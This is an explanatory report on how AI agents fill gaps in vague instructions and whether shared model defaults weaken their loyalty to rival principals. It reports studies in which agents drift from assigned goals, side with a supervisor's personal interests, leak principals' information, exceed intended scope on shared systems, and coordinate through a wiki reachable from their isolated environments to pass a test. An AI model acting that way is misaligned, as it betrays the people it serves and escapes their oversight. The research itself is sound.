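# How AI agents settle what their instructions leave open, and what this does to loyalty

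## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act over many steps with little supervision. It might rewrite a program or manage a price list, and may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. The people and organisations that use agents rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent makes many choices that its instructions don't cover. According to one argument, agents' trained habits settle most of these choices, and every running copy of a model has the same habits. As agents get more freedom to act, their conduct would then depend less on the people they work for and more on tendencies they share with one another. If the argument is right, this matters most where copies of one model work for people whose interests conflict.

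### Two shops and one order

Take two online shops that sell winter coats and compete for the same customers. One sells cheap coats in large numbers. The other sells fewer and dearer coats and lives off customers who come back. Each owner gives a copy of the same model control of the shop's software, along with the order "run our returns and pricing for the winter season". Orders this broad are not far-fetched. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, suggest that firms may gravitate towards phrases such as "optimize inventory" and "maximize revenue". Both copies can start work at once, but the order leaves at least six things open:

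- how many days a customer has to send a coat back;
- who pays the postage on a return;
- whether a customer whose coat comes back late or worn gets a refund, a credit note or nothing;
- whether to follow when the other shop changes a price;
- when to begin marking down winter stock, and how steeply;
- whether to charge more during a cold snap, when coats run short.

An owner would have a view on most of these if anyone asked, and the two owners would probably not have the same view.

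### The terms

According to *AI Agents are not ready*, agents differ from older software because they accept a goal rather than a discrete operation. The agent then breaks the goal into subtasks itself. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, a term from the law of agency. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the word for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should also weigh the interests of third parties, but they are not principals. In the example, the shop owners are principals and the customers are third parties.

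A *copy* is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, but they do not have the same information. For example, the copy at the cheap shop has never read the expensive shop's accounts. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document, points out that instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many exist only briefly, for a subtask whose place in the larger job they cannot see.

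An *open decision* is a choice that an agent must make and that neither its instructions nor the facts of the task settle. Many choices that the instructions leave out are not open decisions, because the facts settle them. For example, the owners' order does not specify the address on the return label, but if the shop has only one warehouse, the agent can only use that address.

A *default* is what a model does at an open decision when it has no sign of what this particular principal wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses the word in much the same way, for what Claude does without specific instructions. A *disposition* is a trained tendency that a model has no matter whom it works for, such as caution with money or sympathy for customers. Dispositions can produce defaults, and they can also affect what a model does where its instructions are clear.

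*Loyalty* here means choosing what serves the principal's interests and wishes, whether or not the instructions cover the decision. It is different from caution. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect their principals' information, describes loyalty as constrained helpfulness and denies that an agent which withholds everything is loyal. Loyalty also doesn't require an agent to do whatever the principal wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) holds that an agent which put its own values above the principal's, and so deprived the principal of benefit, would fail the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes, but it makes an exception for actions that break the law. An agent that refuses to cheat customers of refunds the law guarantees them is therefore not disloyal, even if every copy of the model refuses in the same way. In this report, the word describes conduct rather than legal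 status. *AI agent agency* warns that the legal analogy can lead consumers to assume, wrongly, that an AI agent owes them a legal agent's duties.

Loyalty is hard to secure when instructions leave a decision open, because the principal has given no instruction to check the choice against. In a law-review article, Kolt (2026) counts discretionary authority among the problems that AI agents raise, and doubts that the conventional remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that make fast, uninterpretable decisions.

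Finally, *autonomy* is the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot resolve an obstacle or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, so the agent makes every decision itself.

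### The four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Long tasks contain many decisions that no principal specified.
2. The model's defaults settle those decisions.
3. All copies of a model have the same defaults.
4. So the more autonomy agents have, the more of their conduct follows dispositions that the copies share, and the less of it follows the principal.

Step 4 does not quite follow from the other three, because a default might be a very good estimate of what principals want. An agent that acts on such a default still follows its principal, though indirectly. How much the argument can prove depends on this gap, but the earlier steps need evidence first.

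The obvious evidence for step 1 is a count of the decisions left open to the agent. Someone takes the log of a finished task, marks each point where the agent could reasonably have done something else, and counts those that neither the instructions nor the files had settled. The total should rise as agents take on longer tasks. But a raw total would mislead because it includes choices nobody cares about, such as the name of a temporary file. The decisions that matter are those that change the result for the principal. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, creates such decisions by removing details from the instructions, and rates how critical each missing detail is. The test shows how agents cope with serious gaps, but not how many of them an ordinary owner's instructions contain.

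Step 2 describes only one of the things an agent can do. It can also look for evidence of the principal's wishes, ask, or take its cue from its surroundings. *LHAW* flags agents that begin critical actions before asking necessary questions or that act on assumptions without seeking confirmation. Frequent flags of either kind would partly support step 2, but an assumption can come from a hint in the files as well as from a default.

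There is also evidence that an agent's surroundings can settle what its instructions leave open. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies an episode of June 2026 in which thousands of agents found that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their isolated environments, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and each had to decide where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. For each decision, the probability that an agent chose an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see, above all on the page in front of it. The resulting pages were internally consistent but differed from one another. One can fairly reply that copying is itself a default, but the finding still weakens the argument, because someone who knew only that default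 could not have predicted what any agent wrote.

Step 3 is hardly in doubt on a narrow reading. Copies with the same weights and the same input have the same probability of giving each response, so their responses differ only by chance. But the two shops' copies have different inputs, so the argument works only if they choose alike despite the differences. *different senses in which two ais can be the same* gives some reason to expect this. When one model plays every role in a debate, the two debaters may occupy symmetric positions and behave alike, while the judge's position is easy for the model to tell apart and carried very different incentives in training. Two shop managers with one order between them seem to be in much the same position as the two debaters.

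How much the differences in input matter has to be determined by experiment, and more difference does not always mean less agreement. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), groups of four agents received prompts that differed only in an identifying line. In one condition each agent had its own identifier, but all the identifiers began with their time of creation. Read as fractions of the possible range, they all came out near 1/157, below a threshold of one third, and participation rose to 0.95 and 0.93, so nearly all the agents did the same thing despite their distinct inputs. Likewise, the two shops' different accounts will lead the copies to decide differently only if the model's way of deciding responds to what differs between those accounts.

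Evidence for step 3 must also separate similarities caused by the model from similarities caused by the facts. If both shops cut prices in March because nobody buys coats in spring, this reveals nothing about defaults. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, fits a regression of each model's actions on the observable state of the market, uses it to predict that model's actions in fresh scenarios, and subtracts the predictions from the model's actual actions. It then correlates the remainders between pairs of models. A high correlation suggests that the models act alike in ways the situation does not explain. But the regression is linear, so if two models respond to the facts in the same sensible but non-linear way, their agreement will also end up in the remainder and look like a shared habit. The study leaves open whether its results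 hold outside finance.

To test step 4, one would give copies of a model different principals, or different amounts of autonomy, and see how closely their conduct follows the principal. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) bears on the first comparison. In 5,757 trials, models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. The models could read a document showing that the chief executive's bonus depended on an operating-income target. Cutting investment would help reach that target but reduce long-term value. The models' recommendations leaned towards the personal interests of the supervisor they reported to, even though nobody had asked for this, and they did so even when the instructions told the models to be objective.

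The lean is a disposition, and it counts against step 4 because it attaches each model to a particular person. Copies that share it would work against each other when they report to rivals. It is also not quite loyalty. The supervisor's bonus conflicted with the company's long-term value, and a shop owner might be unhappy to find that the agent sides with the shop's manager.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives step 4 more support. It tested 13 frontier models on tasks where an agent represents one person in dealings with others, and it attributes disloyalty to the usual training objective of helping whoever is currently speaking. A prompt designed to keep the agent loyal brought Claude-Sonnet's rate of harm to 19.4 per cent, but neither this prompt nor additional training removed the trade-off between leaking the principal's information and refusing too much. So a general tendency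 can conflict with the principal's interests. In those tests, though, a counterparty was actively pressuring the agent, whereas nobody pressures the shops' copies when they choose a return period.

### When copies serve rivals

Rivals ordinarily rely on having separate agents. If the two owners hired two human managers, the managers would have different blind spots and sympathies, and one shop could benefit from a bad decision at the other. Developers already expect copies of one model to take opposing roles. Anthropic describes Claude negotiating for one person against another instance of Claude that acts for someone else. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

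People disagree about whether two such copies are two agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) tells a story about a household whose AI systems have broken computer-crime law, and asks whether the 18 Claudes involved are one agent, because they start out as identical copies, or 18, because each has its own tasks and memory. The shop owners don't need to settle that question, but they do need to know what determines the copies' choices. If each copy settles the six open decisions from its own owner's accounts and wishes, the owners have two agents in any sense they would care about. But they may not have two independent agents if the same dispositions settle the decisions at both shops, even though the copies have never communicated.

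### A shared guess and a shared aim

Copies may choose alike for two reasons. A *shared guess* is the same estimate, made by every copy, of what a principal would want. Both shops' copies might allow 30 days for returns because each estimates that a shop owner would probably want that. A *shared aim* is an end that every copy pursues for its own sake, whoever the principal is. Both copies might hold coat prices down in the cold snap because the model favours cheap coats for customers, whatever the owners would prefer. Both terms describe how choices respond to information, and they apply whether or not a model has wishes in the way a person does.

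An observer may be unable to tell from a single decision whether a copy is guessing what its owner wants or pursuing an aim. A copy that holds prices down in a cold snap might be trying to favour customers, or it might estimate that owners dislike a reputation for profiteering. If the copy at the cheap shop then learns that late returns are ruining its owner, it should revise its guesses about the return period, postage and worn coats, but an aim of favouring customers need not change. A copy with that aim could obey an explicit order about cold-snap prices and still favour customers in the markdowns, postage and credit notes, wherever the order leaves room, so one obedient answer does not rule out a shared aim. Better evidence would be that copies at both shops lean in the same direction across many open decisions, and continue to do so when they have good evidence that their owners want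 something else.

One drawback of a shared guess is that its errors are shared too. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calculates how much information several agents provide when their errors correlate. However many agents there are, their combined information cannot exceed 1/(σ² + γν²), where ν² is the variance of each agent's own error in reading the evidence, γ is the correlation of those errors between agents, and σ² is the variance of the error that all agents have in common whatever their model. If σ² is zero and γ is one half, two copies provide as much information as 1.33 independent agents, and a thousand copies provide slightly less than two independent agents would.

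The formula concerns agents that estimate the same quantity, but the wishes of two shop owners are two different quantities. It therefore applies only to the part of the model's guess that concerns shop owners in general. If the model is wrong about that part, it is wrong at both shops in the same week, and neither shop has a better policy that the other owner could learn from.

*AI agent agency* lists a human agent's duties as loyalty, obedience, care and candor. A copy that tries to serve its owner but misjudges what return period the owner wants has, at worst, failed in care. It would fail in loyalty if it gave up the owner's revenue to serve a goal of the model's own.

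The argument's strongest conclusion is that agents with enough autonomy serve a common end even when their principals are rivals, so the rivals have something closer to one agent between them. This requires the copies to share aims. If it is true, an owner cannot restore loyalty just by explaining more, since the copy never lacked an explanation. A weaker conclusion is that rivals come to depend on one estimate of what people like them want, so they act more alike and make the same mistakes together. This requires only that the copies share guesses, and it can hold even if every copy is doing its best for its owner. Proof that copies choose alike when their instructions leave a decision open would strongly support the weaker conclusion. The stronger one would remain undecided until someone showed that the copies keep to those choices even when their principals evidently want something else.

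## How many decisions a long task leaves open

The argument begins with the claim that long tasks contain many decisions no principal specified. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts have similar gaps. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for each action in every state of the world, which would keep the agent's incentives aligned with the principal's objective whatever happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that people can rarely write such a contract, and argue that the same problem arises with AI. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it omits exceptions that both sides intend, such as that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

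### Why instructions have gaps

Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case. A shop owner may never have considered what to refund when a customer returns one coat from a two-for-one offer. People often discover such gaps only when someone points them out. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), users saw a running list of an agent's decisions while it worked, and one said it helped to find "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". More planning would catch some of these cases, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, reports that many of an agent's assumptions occur at points that nobody can predict during planning.

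Other gaps exist because writing a term would take more work than it saves. An owner could work out a refund for every possible combination of missing buttons and late parcels, but that would take longer than handling the few parcels that need one. Still other gaps exist because nobody can state a wish in terms a third party could check. Economists call such wishes non-contractible. The owner of the expensive shop may want regular customers to feel well looked after, and recognise when they do, but be unable to state a test for it.

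People also leave things out on purpose. The parties to a contract may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Similarly, according to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), some programmers who use agents intentionally avoid specifying everything while they are still exploring what they want. Other decisions don't interest the principal. One participant in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a designer who did not code, wanted suggestions about spacing and fonts but not about her application's algorithm, so an agent that picks the algorithm for her is hardly disloyal.

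Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about reward functions, which score a model's behaviour during training, rather than orders to a finished agent. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, which restates the argument for language models. The reasons also apply to orders, since an owner has no more foresight or spare time than a developer. But an owner can amend an order in the middle of a task, which makes gaps easier to repair. A reward function and an order can also leave the same case open, and if neither the developer nor the owner foresaw that case, nobody chose what the agent does in it.

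### An illustrative count

The theory shows that gaps will remain, but not how many. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose an instruction settles 20 decisions, and compare a short task with a long one.

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 25 | 400 |
| Settled by the instruction | 20 | 20 |
| Unstated | 5 (20%) | 380 (95%) |
| Fixed by the goal and the environment | about 4 | 300 |
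| Open | about 1 (4%) | 80 (20%) |

The rise in the share of unstated decisions from 20 to 95 per cent supports the argument less strongly than it seems to, because the goal and the existing environment (files, accounts, stock) may settle many of them. If they settle 300 of the long task's 380 unstated decisions, only 80 are open, a fifth of all the decisions in the task. If they settle the same proportion in the short task, about one is open. The long task then has about eighty times as many open decisions, though they are still a minority of its total.

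More generally, let N be the number of decisions in the task, k the number that the instruction settles, and f the fraction of the rest that the goal and the environment fix. The open share is then (1 − k/N)(1 − f). If N grows while k and f stay the same, this share approaches 1 − f, which is 21 per cent in the example, so a task with 4,000 decisions would have about 838 open ones. Open decisions can become a majority only if the goal and the environment fix less than half of what the instruction leaves out.

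Both k and f can change. A general rule, such as a ban on changing any price by more than 5 per cent in a day, can settle one decision in a short task and hundreds in a long one, so counting instructions understates how much they cover. Still, people seem to keep their messages to agents short. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions of work on one codebase, with 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own. Over 80 per cent of the prompts had 100 words or fewer. The project also loaded background documents for its agents, which may have made longer prompts unnecessary. In the formula's terms, a small k went with a higher f.

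The size of f depends on the kind of decision. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code made the right choice every time when the answer was visible in the existing code, such as which date picker a dashboard already used. When the decision required knowledge of the product, it was right between 0 and 33 per cent of the time. For example, it added an audit log that a security standard called for in only one case out of three. The counts are tiny, and the test promotes Brief, a commercial product that supplies agents with such knowledge. But the pattern is plausible, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent that had to list "churned" users, meaning those who had left, counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, although the organisation had its own definition.

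If this holds generally, the environment tends to determine technical details, so the decisions left open are disproportionately about policy, where principals are more likely to differ. In the shops, for example, the right return period may not be written anywhere.

### Counts from real tasks

In a small experiment reported in *The default answer*, the company that makes Brief gave Claude Opus 4.8 a one-file web service that saves messages. A one-sentence ticket asked for a rate limit so that nobody could spam the service. In three fresh runs with identical input, the model logged the same twelve choices that the ticket left open. For example, it allowed ten requests a minute, treated each internet address as one user, and kept the count in the memory of a single process. The runs differed only in the wording of one error message.

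Brief's count of twelve decisions relies on the model's own account of its work, and Brief sells a remedy for the problem it describes. The company calls twelve a minimum, because the model may have made choices it did not list. But some of the twelve were hardly open. The status code for a blocked request has a conventional answer, whereas the limit of ten requests a minute could break a promise to a customer. Twelve is therefore the number of decisions the instructions left unstated, and the number of open ones that matter is probably smaller.

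Academic work on data analysis provides more careful counts, though of something slightly different. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. They compared the analyses using a list of 174 decisions. But the list pools the choices of many teams, and each entry is a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether an analysis uses a particular estimator, so a single analysis involves fewer than 174 separate questions.

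Their second test shows more about what written descriptions omit. The agents had to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published paper on the same question. Neither the paper nor its supplement mentioned four choices about the sample, including how to treat a code for "no answer" in the income data. The agents made different defensible choices in different runs, and the number of respondents shifted by up to about 1,000. Working from the written methods alone, they matched at most about 1 per cent of the coefficients exactly. With the original code, they matched all of them. Other undocumented details, such as a rounding convention, contributed to this gap. Yet from the methods alone the agents still got the sign and significance right in 68.6 and 77.8 per cent of cases, so the omissions changed the finding much less often than the exact values.

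The count also depends on the unit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes a raw decision point, which is one concrete action in one analysis, from a fork, which is a set of mutually exclusive answers to the same question. Forks are the better unit for the argument about loyalty, because an action with no alternative leaves the agent nothing to decide. A list drawn up beforehand will miss some forks. *ForkSCOPE* cites an earlier study of AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recovered items fell outside the researchers' fixed list. The *ForkSCOPE* method works from the code and the accompanying report. It flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the report, so a principal who reads only the report will not learn about them.

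There is far more data on who makes the decisions than on how many there are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

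This measures how users and the agent divide the decisions, but not how many decisions were open. Claude's choice of which file to edit, for example, may not have been open if the fault lay in only one file. The 30 per cent of planning decisions that Claude made are more relevant, since a principal is likely to care what counts as done. Where Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, against about eight where users kept control of execution. Longer stretches of work therefore went together with more delegated planning, but they also went together with expertise. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five, and the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions. So a longer stretch of work does not prove that the instruction was vaguer. The study also leaves out non-interactive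 use, where nobody is present to make decisions along the way, so its figures probably overstate the principal's share of the decisions in autonomous work.

### How fast tasks are getting longer

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can manage comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length at which the model should succeed half the time. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

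Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR introduced its method in early 2025 and updated the estimates with more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, reads the updated data as growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days, compared with about three times a year before 2024. The exact rate is uncertain because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, after the post appeared. Long horizons are also hard to measure. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

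Putting this tenfold yearly growth into the formula could overstate the growth in open decisions. A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works alone, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. They also often write in one go what a person would write in many steps, so the number of decisions need not rise in proportion to the hours.

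A more serious difficulty is that METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can score, which removes most of the open decisions. The horizon therefore measures how long a task agents can complete once somebody has defined success. It supports the claim that owners will be able to hand over longer tasks, but one still has to assume that they will do so and that their instructions won't grow in proportion. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which might make owners hesitate to hand them over.

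METR also compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers, who know little about the organisation they work for. An experienced shop manager knows why the last owner stopped offering free returns, but a newcomer doesn't, and neither does an agent unless somebody has written it down. The same task can therefore leave more decisions open to an agent than to the person it replaces.

### Which open decisions matter

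A count also ignores how much each decision matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of different omissions using seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one with full information, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

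Unclear goals lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask and nobody replied. Unclear context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73 points, so an owner who checked only whether the job got done would notice almost nothing wrong.

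The figure of 73 points needs some care because the test holds agents to constraints that nobody told them about, and Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that could reach protected information or break the rules. An agent in an ordinary office may have fewer such opportunities. Comparing the two figures still shows that an agent can finish a job well while getting an unstated limit wrong.

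*When Convenience Becomes Risk* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the limits people leave unsaid into six kinds. It studies OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and change files on its user's system.

| Unstated limit | What an agent might do to finish the task |
|---|---|
| Privilege: how much authority it may take | Run commands as administrator or loosen file permissions |
| Scope: what it may look at | Read secret keys or unrelated project folders |
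| Persistence: whether changes may outlast the task | Install software system-wide or alter start-up settings |
| Exposure: who else may gain access | Open firewall ports or switch off authentication |
| Provenance: whose software it may trust | Install third-party packages or run unfamiliar scripts |
| Recovery cost: what it may sacrifice in a repair | Overwrite configurations or delete lock files |

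A request to make an app accessible to collaborators leaves open how widely to expose it. The agent could open a temporary connection that requires a login, or put the app on the public internet without a login. Either would meet the request. Lu and colleagues found that clearer hints about where to work led to more contained plans for set-up and repair, but requests for access still led towards broad exposure. Their evidence is a small number of traces, many from dry runs, so it shows that such plans occur but not how often.

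People do not always need to state these limits in each task. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyses users' posts about OpenClaw, reports that people set the agent's access to files, credentials and networks when they installed it. One user ran it on a rented server so that it could not reach his own files. A setting like that sets the agent's scope for every later task, however long. Settings can also be poorly chosen. Another user complained that the defaults left the agent's control panel open to anyone who found its address.

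The most valuable detail in an instruction may be the name of the thing to act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running software systems, and finds that an unnamed target is the main reason they act on the wrong thing or on too many things. On shared systems that control deployment, traffic or capacity, agents went beyond the intended scope in 60 to 77 per cent of runs. Vague wording about the purpose did less damage when only one target was possible, because the environment then settled the decision. So one missing detail can matter more than a dozen others. An owner who orders a markdown on slow stock, for example, should probably first specify which coats to mark down.

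### When agents drift from their instructions

Agents can also depart from instructions that did settle the matter. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. Each had a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, and received news and emails that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly ordering it to change its goal. The drift score compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, the score was 0.2.

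With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced the drift considerably. In another version, the agent first pursued profit for between 2 and 64 rounds as a step towards its real goal, then had to switch back to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more agents drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest version it failed to sell many of the wrong stocks it already held. The other models drifted much more, and agents were generally worse at undoing old choices than at making new ones.

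Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless repeated text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the instruction did not explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past responses with random strings, performance worsened as the strings accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

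The four models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, which held to their goal well even under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often adopted its drift and did not correct it. This matters when a long task passes from one agent to another. Drift is also hard to catch. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds gradually through actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may reveal it only after much of the work is done.

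An agent can also lose track of a constraint. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models on web, database, operating-system and robotics tasks, and lengthened the tasks step by step. Planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, became the dominant failures as the tasks grew. In the illustrative count, an agent that forgot all 20 settled decisions would add at most 20 open decisions to the existing 80, but those 20 are the ones the owner thought worth writing down.

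Drift clearly weakens the principal's control over the agent, but it is less clear whether it moves copies towards a common end. In the trading tests, agents drifted both towards profit and away from it, depending on the messages they received and on what they or a predecessor had already done, so copies with different histories could drift in different directions. There is also some evidence for a common end. Messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which the models are trained to aim for, and agents drifted further when moving away from profit than when moving towards it. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the difference in how far agents drifted came from the models' own preferences or from subtle differences between the texts used to pressure them.

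## How an agent settles an open decision

When the copy at the cheap shop has to set a return period without instructions, it can draw on four things. It may have evidence about this owner, such as an email complaining about people who wear a coat for a month and then return it. The shop's files and systems may contain a number, for example on last winter's returns page. The model's developer may have written rules for cases that instructions don't cover. Finally, the model may write "30 days" out of habit from training, because many of the return policies it learned from allow 30 days.

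The developer's rules and the trained habits are the same for every principal. The other two usually differ between shops, though two shops that rent the same software may have the same default setting. Their copies would then agree because of the software, and copies of two different models might agree just as closely.

So the second step of the argument, that a model's defaults settle open decisions, holds only where the agent has no evidence about the principal or the files. Usually there is at least a hint, and the agent has to decide how much weight to give it. The standard statistical answer to this problem is a useful benchmark because it describes an agent whose only aim is to serve its principal.

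### Guessing from a noisy sign

Call a piece of evidence about a principal's wish a *sign*, and the error in it *noise*. The best guess is a weighted average:

choice = w × (sign of this principal's wish) + (1 − w) × (the model's starting point)

w = variance among principals ÷ (variance among principals + variance of the noise)

The starting point is what the model would choose without any sign of what its principal wants. Ideally, it equals the average of what principals of this kind want. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average, and the variance is its square.

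The weight w balances two errors, since relying more on the sign takes in more of its noise and relying more on the average misses more of what is unusual about this principal. If V is the variance among principals, N is the variance of the noise, and the noise is unrelated to what the principal wants, then the average squared error of the choice is w²N + (1 − w)²V. This is smallest when wN = (1 − w)V, which gives the formula for w. Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

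Suppose shop owners' ideal return periods average 30 days, with a standard deviation of 10. The owner of Shop A, the cheap one, wants 15 days, and the owner of Shop B, the expensive one, wants 50. To keep luck out of the comparison, let each sign take its average value, which is the period the owner wants.

If the sign is poor, such as an offhand remark about returns in an old email, its noise might have a standard deviation of 30 days. Then w = 100 ÷ (100 + 900) = 0.1. Shop A's copy chooses 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.5 days and shop B's copy chooses 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 days. The copies' choices differ by only 3.5 days, although the owners' wishes differ by 35.

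A good sign, such as a returns policy the owner wrote herself two years ago, might have noise of only 5 days. Then w = 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the copies choose 18 and 46 days.

The copies that chose 28.5 and 32 days were completely loyal. An agent that relied entirely on the poor sign would typically miss its owner's wish by 30 days, and one that ignored the sign would miss by 10. The weighted guess typically misses by about 9.5 days, which is the best available. Even a fully loyal agent makes similar choices for different principals when it knows little about them, so similarity alone is not evidence of disloyalty.

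If every shop used such an agent, return periods across the trade could become much more alike. The periods owners want have a standard deviation of 10 days. The periods the agents chose would have a standard deviation of about 3 days if they had only poor signs of what the owners wanted, and about 9 if the signs were good. Round numbers would make the shops even more alike. If the software offered only 14, 30 or 60 days, 28.5 and 32 would both become 30, while 18 and 46 would become 14 and 60.

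### When the starting point is wrong

The model's starting point may differ from the true average. It might start from 40 days, for example, because it learned mostly from the policies of large retailers, which can afford to be generous.

| Noise in the sign | Starting point | w | Shop A (wants 15) | Shop B (wants 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 0.1 | 28.5 | 32 |
| 30 days | 40 days | 0.1 | 37.5 | 41 |
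| 5 days | 30 days | 0.8 | 18 | 46 |
| 5 days | 40 days | 0.8 | 20 | 48 |

When the signs are poor, the wrong starting point adds the same nine days at both rival shops. By chance, this brings shop B closer to what its owner wants, but it takes shop A further away. Across all shops, the typical miss rises from about 9.5 days to about 13. Asking a second copy would not reveal the problem, because it also starts from 40.

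With good signs, the same mistake adds only two days, as expected of a shared guess. If the model instead added ten days to each period because of a shared aim to favour customers, the ten days would remain however much the owner explained.

An agent can also fail to respond to good evidence without having any aim of its own. Suppose it underestimates how much owners differ, assuming a standard deviation of 3 days instead of 10. Even with the good sign, it would then use a w of about 0.26 and choose roughly 26 and 35 days. The agent is still trying to serve each owner, so it fails in care more than in loyalty. The direction of the errors helps to identify this failure, because an agent that trusts its evidence too little makes shop A's period too long and shop B's too short, whereas one that favours customers makes both too long.

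The formula treats a period that is a week too long as no worse than one that is a week too short, but the owner of the expensive shop might lose a regular customer over a period that is too short and hardly notice one that is too long. A loyal agent would lean towards the less harmful mistake. The formula also assumes that the owner already has a wish for the agent to estimate. An owner who has never thought about prices in a cold snap has no wish yet, so the agent can at best estimate what she would say if she did think about them.

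### Default rules in contract law

Courts have long had to settle matters that a document leaves open. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) suggests that AI could learn from how lawyers handle such cases, and uses fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in another's interest, as an example.

In contract law, a *default rule* is a term that applies when the parties have not chosen one. There are three kinds, and the third gets its name from a 1989 article by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner.

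The first kind supplies *the term most parties would want*. If a contract for goods omits the price, for example, American sales law supplies a reasonable one. Most people then don't have to write the term down, and those who want something else can say so. In the formula, w is zero and the court uses only the starting point.

The second kind supplies *the term these parties would have wanted*. In *Wood v. Lucy*, a 1917 American case, a fashion designer gave a businessman the exclusive right to market her products in return for a share of the profits. The contract never said he had to market anything. Judge Cardozo held that he had promised to make reasonable efforts, because an exclusive deal with a profit share made little sense otherwise. The court relied heavily on the rest of the contract as a sign of what the parties wanted.

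The third kind, the *penalty default*, is a term that at least one party would not want. It is meant to make that party speak up, not to estimate what anyone wants. In American sales law, for example, courts will supply a missing price but generally not a missing quantity, so a buyer who leaves out the quantity may have no enforceable contract. The parties can state the quantity far more easily than a court can work it out.

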